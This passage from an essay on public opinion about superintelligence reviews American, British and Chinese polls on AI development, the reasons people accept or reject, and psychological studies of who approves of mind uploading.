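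Other polls are more consistent about men than about young people. In the Fox News poll, men and Republicans were also more willing to move ahead, but so were voters over 65, and voters under 30 were more cautious. Pew likewise found that adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society, although they use it more. But YouGov found that people under 45 were more likely than older people to think the pace was about right (28% against 18%). Young adults may be unusually divided, with some of the strongest supporters and many of the strongest opponents.

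### Wanting the benefits without the hurry

Many people who oppose building superhuman AI under current conditions still see good reasons to develop it. In the 2025 survey, 67% said that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason, and 66% said the same about creating abundance. More than half accepted each of the other four reasons: competing with other countries (59%), ending disease, ageing and death (58%), exploring space (56%) and expanding human abilities and consciousness (53%). Yet 64% thought that nobody should build it until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. At least 31% must therefore have accepted the scientific benefits as a good reason while opposing development under current conditions.

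Kurzweil and Bostrom want superintelligence because it could lengthen life, but the public is less sure about that goal than about curing disease. In the survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 8% called it a bad one. For superhuman AI, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason, and 22% called it a bad one. Support may be lower partly because people distrust the more powerful AI. But many people who want a cure for cancer may not want to live to 1,000, and Bostrom's argument for haste would be much less persuasive to them.

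Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a similar mixture of hope and unease about AI in general. About 66% of Americans agreed that it would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", a view similar to the Extropians'. Half disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a majority of likely voters preferred measures to make AI safe over either an outright ban or leaving companies alone.

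Fear of extinction explains only part of the public's caution, so a company that proved its superintelligence would never kill anyone might still face public hostility. YouGov asked people whether they agreed with Yudkowsky's claim, without naming him, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 73% were worried about hacking.

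In the 2025 survey, about 23% of respondents called the "potential extinction of humanity" a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. It is very unlikely that nearly a quarter of Americans support successionism and would be happy for machines to replace them. Some respondents probably thought extinction was too far-fetched to count. Others may have missed that they were rating a reason *not* to do something, and ticked "very bad" because extinction would be very bad. Almost the same share gave that answer about every other risk on the list, as we would expect if many people had misread the scale.

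The same survey also found that far more people expect superhuman AI soon than want it soon. About 49% of respondents thought it would arrive within five years, nearly ten times as many as wanted it as quickly as possible.

### Who approves of radical technology

Opinion polls show which groups are more favourable, but not much about why. The Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues have studied the related question of who approves of mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. In "What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?" (2018), they asked people to judge a story about a scientist who uploads himself.

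Familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval of mind uploading. People who were more anxious about death also tended to approve. Those who cared a lot about purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, tended to condemn it. One possible explanation is that uploading abandons the body, which people who want to keep the body pure could find repellent even if nobody gets hurt.

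The results match the histories of several advocates. Yudkowsky decided how to spend his life after reading Vinge's fiction, and Kurzweil has been trying to defeat death since his father died. But the studies can't show that science fiction changes anyone's mind, since people who already like strange technology may read more of the genre.

In a later study of about 1,000 people, "The Dark Path to Eternal Life" (2021), Laakasuo's group found that people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, were more likely to approve of uploading. Opponents of the technology may read too much into this result, because it describes only an average tendency. A person can also approve of uploading because she wants to save her dying husband.

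These studies also concern a different choice, because the scientist in the story risks only himself, whereas a superintelligence would affect everybody. Someone might defend the scientist's right to upload his mind and still vote to ban superintelligence.

### Outside the United States

In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans were more concerned, which put the United States at the top of the survey along with a few other countries, such as Italy and Australia. In South Korea only 16% were more concerned, but the most common answer there was that people felt both equally.

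The contrast with China is even greater. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Part of the difference comes from the samples, because Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Chinese people have also seen new technology and rising incomes arrive together for decades, so they may have better reason than Americans to expect the next technology to help them.

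People can like AI products without wanting superintelligence soon, and a small survey suggests that optimism and caution can go together in China too. After the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in a 2023 letter, the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing asked 566 people in China about the letter. Just over a quarter supported the pause, but about nine in ten wanted every large AI model to come under a framework for ethics, safety and governance.

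British opinion about superintelligence seems close to American opinion. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and 60% favoured a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. In 2023, 63% of American voters wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. Neither poll offered the option of waiting for proof of safety, so some of the British supporters of a ban might also settle for a delay.
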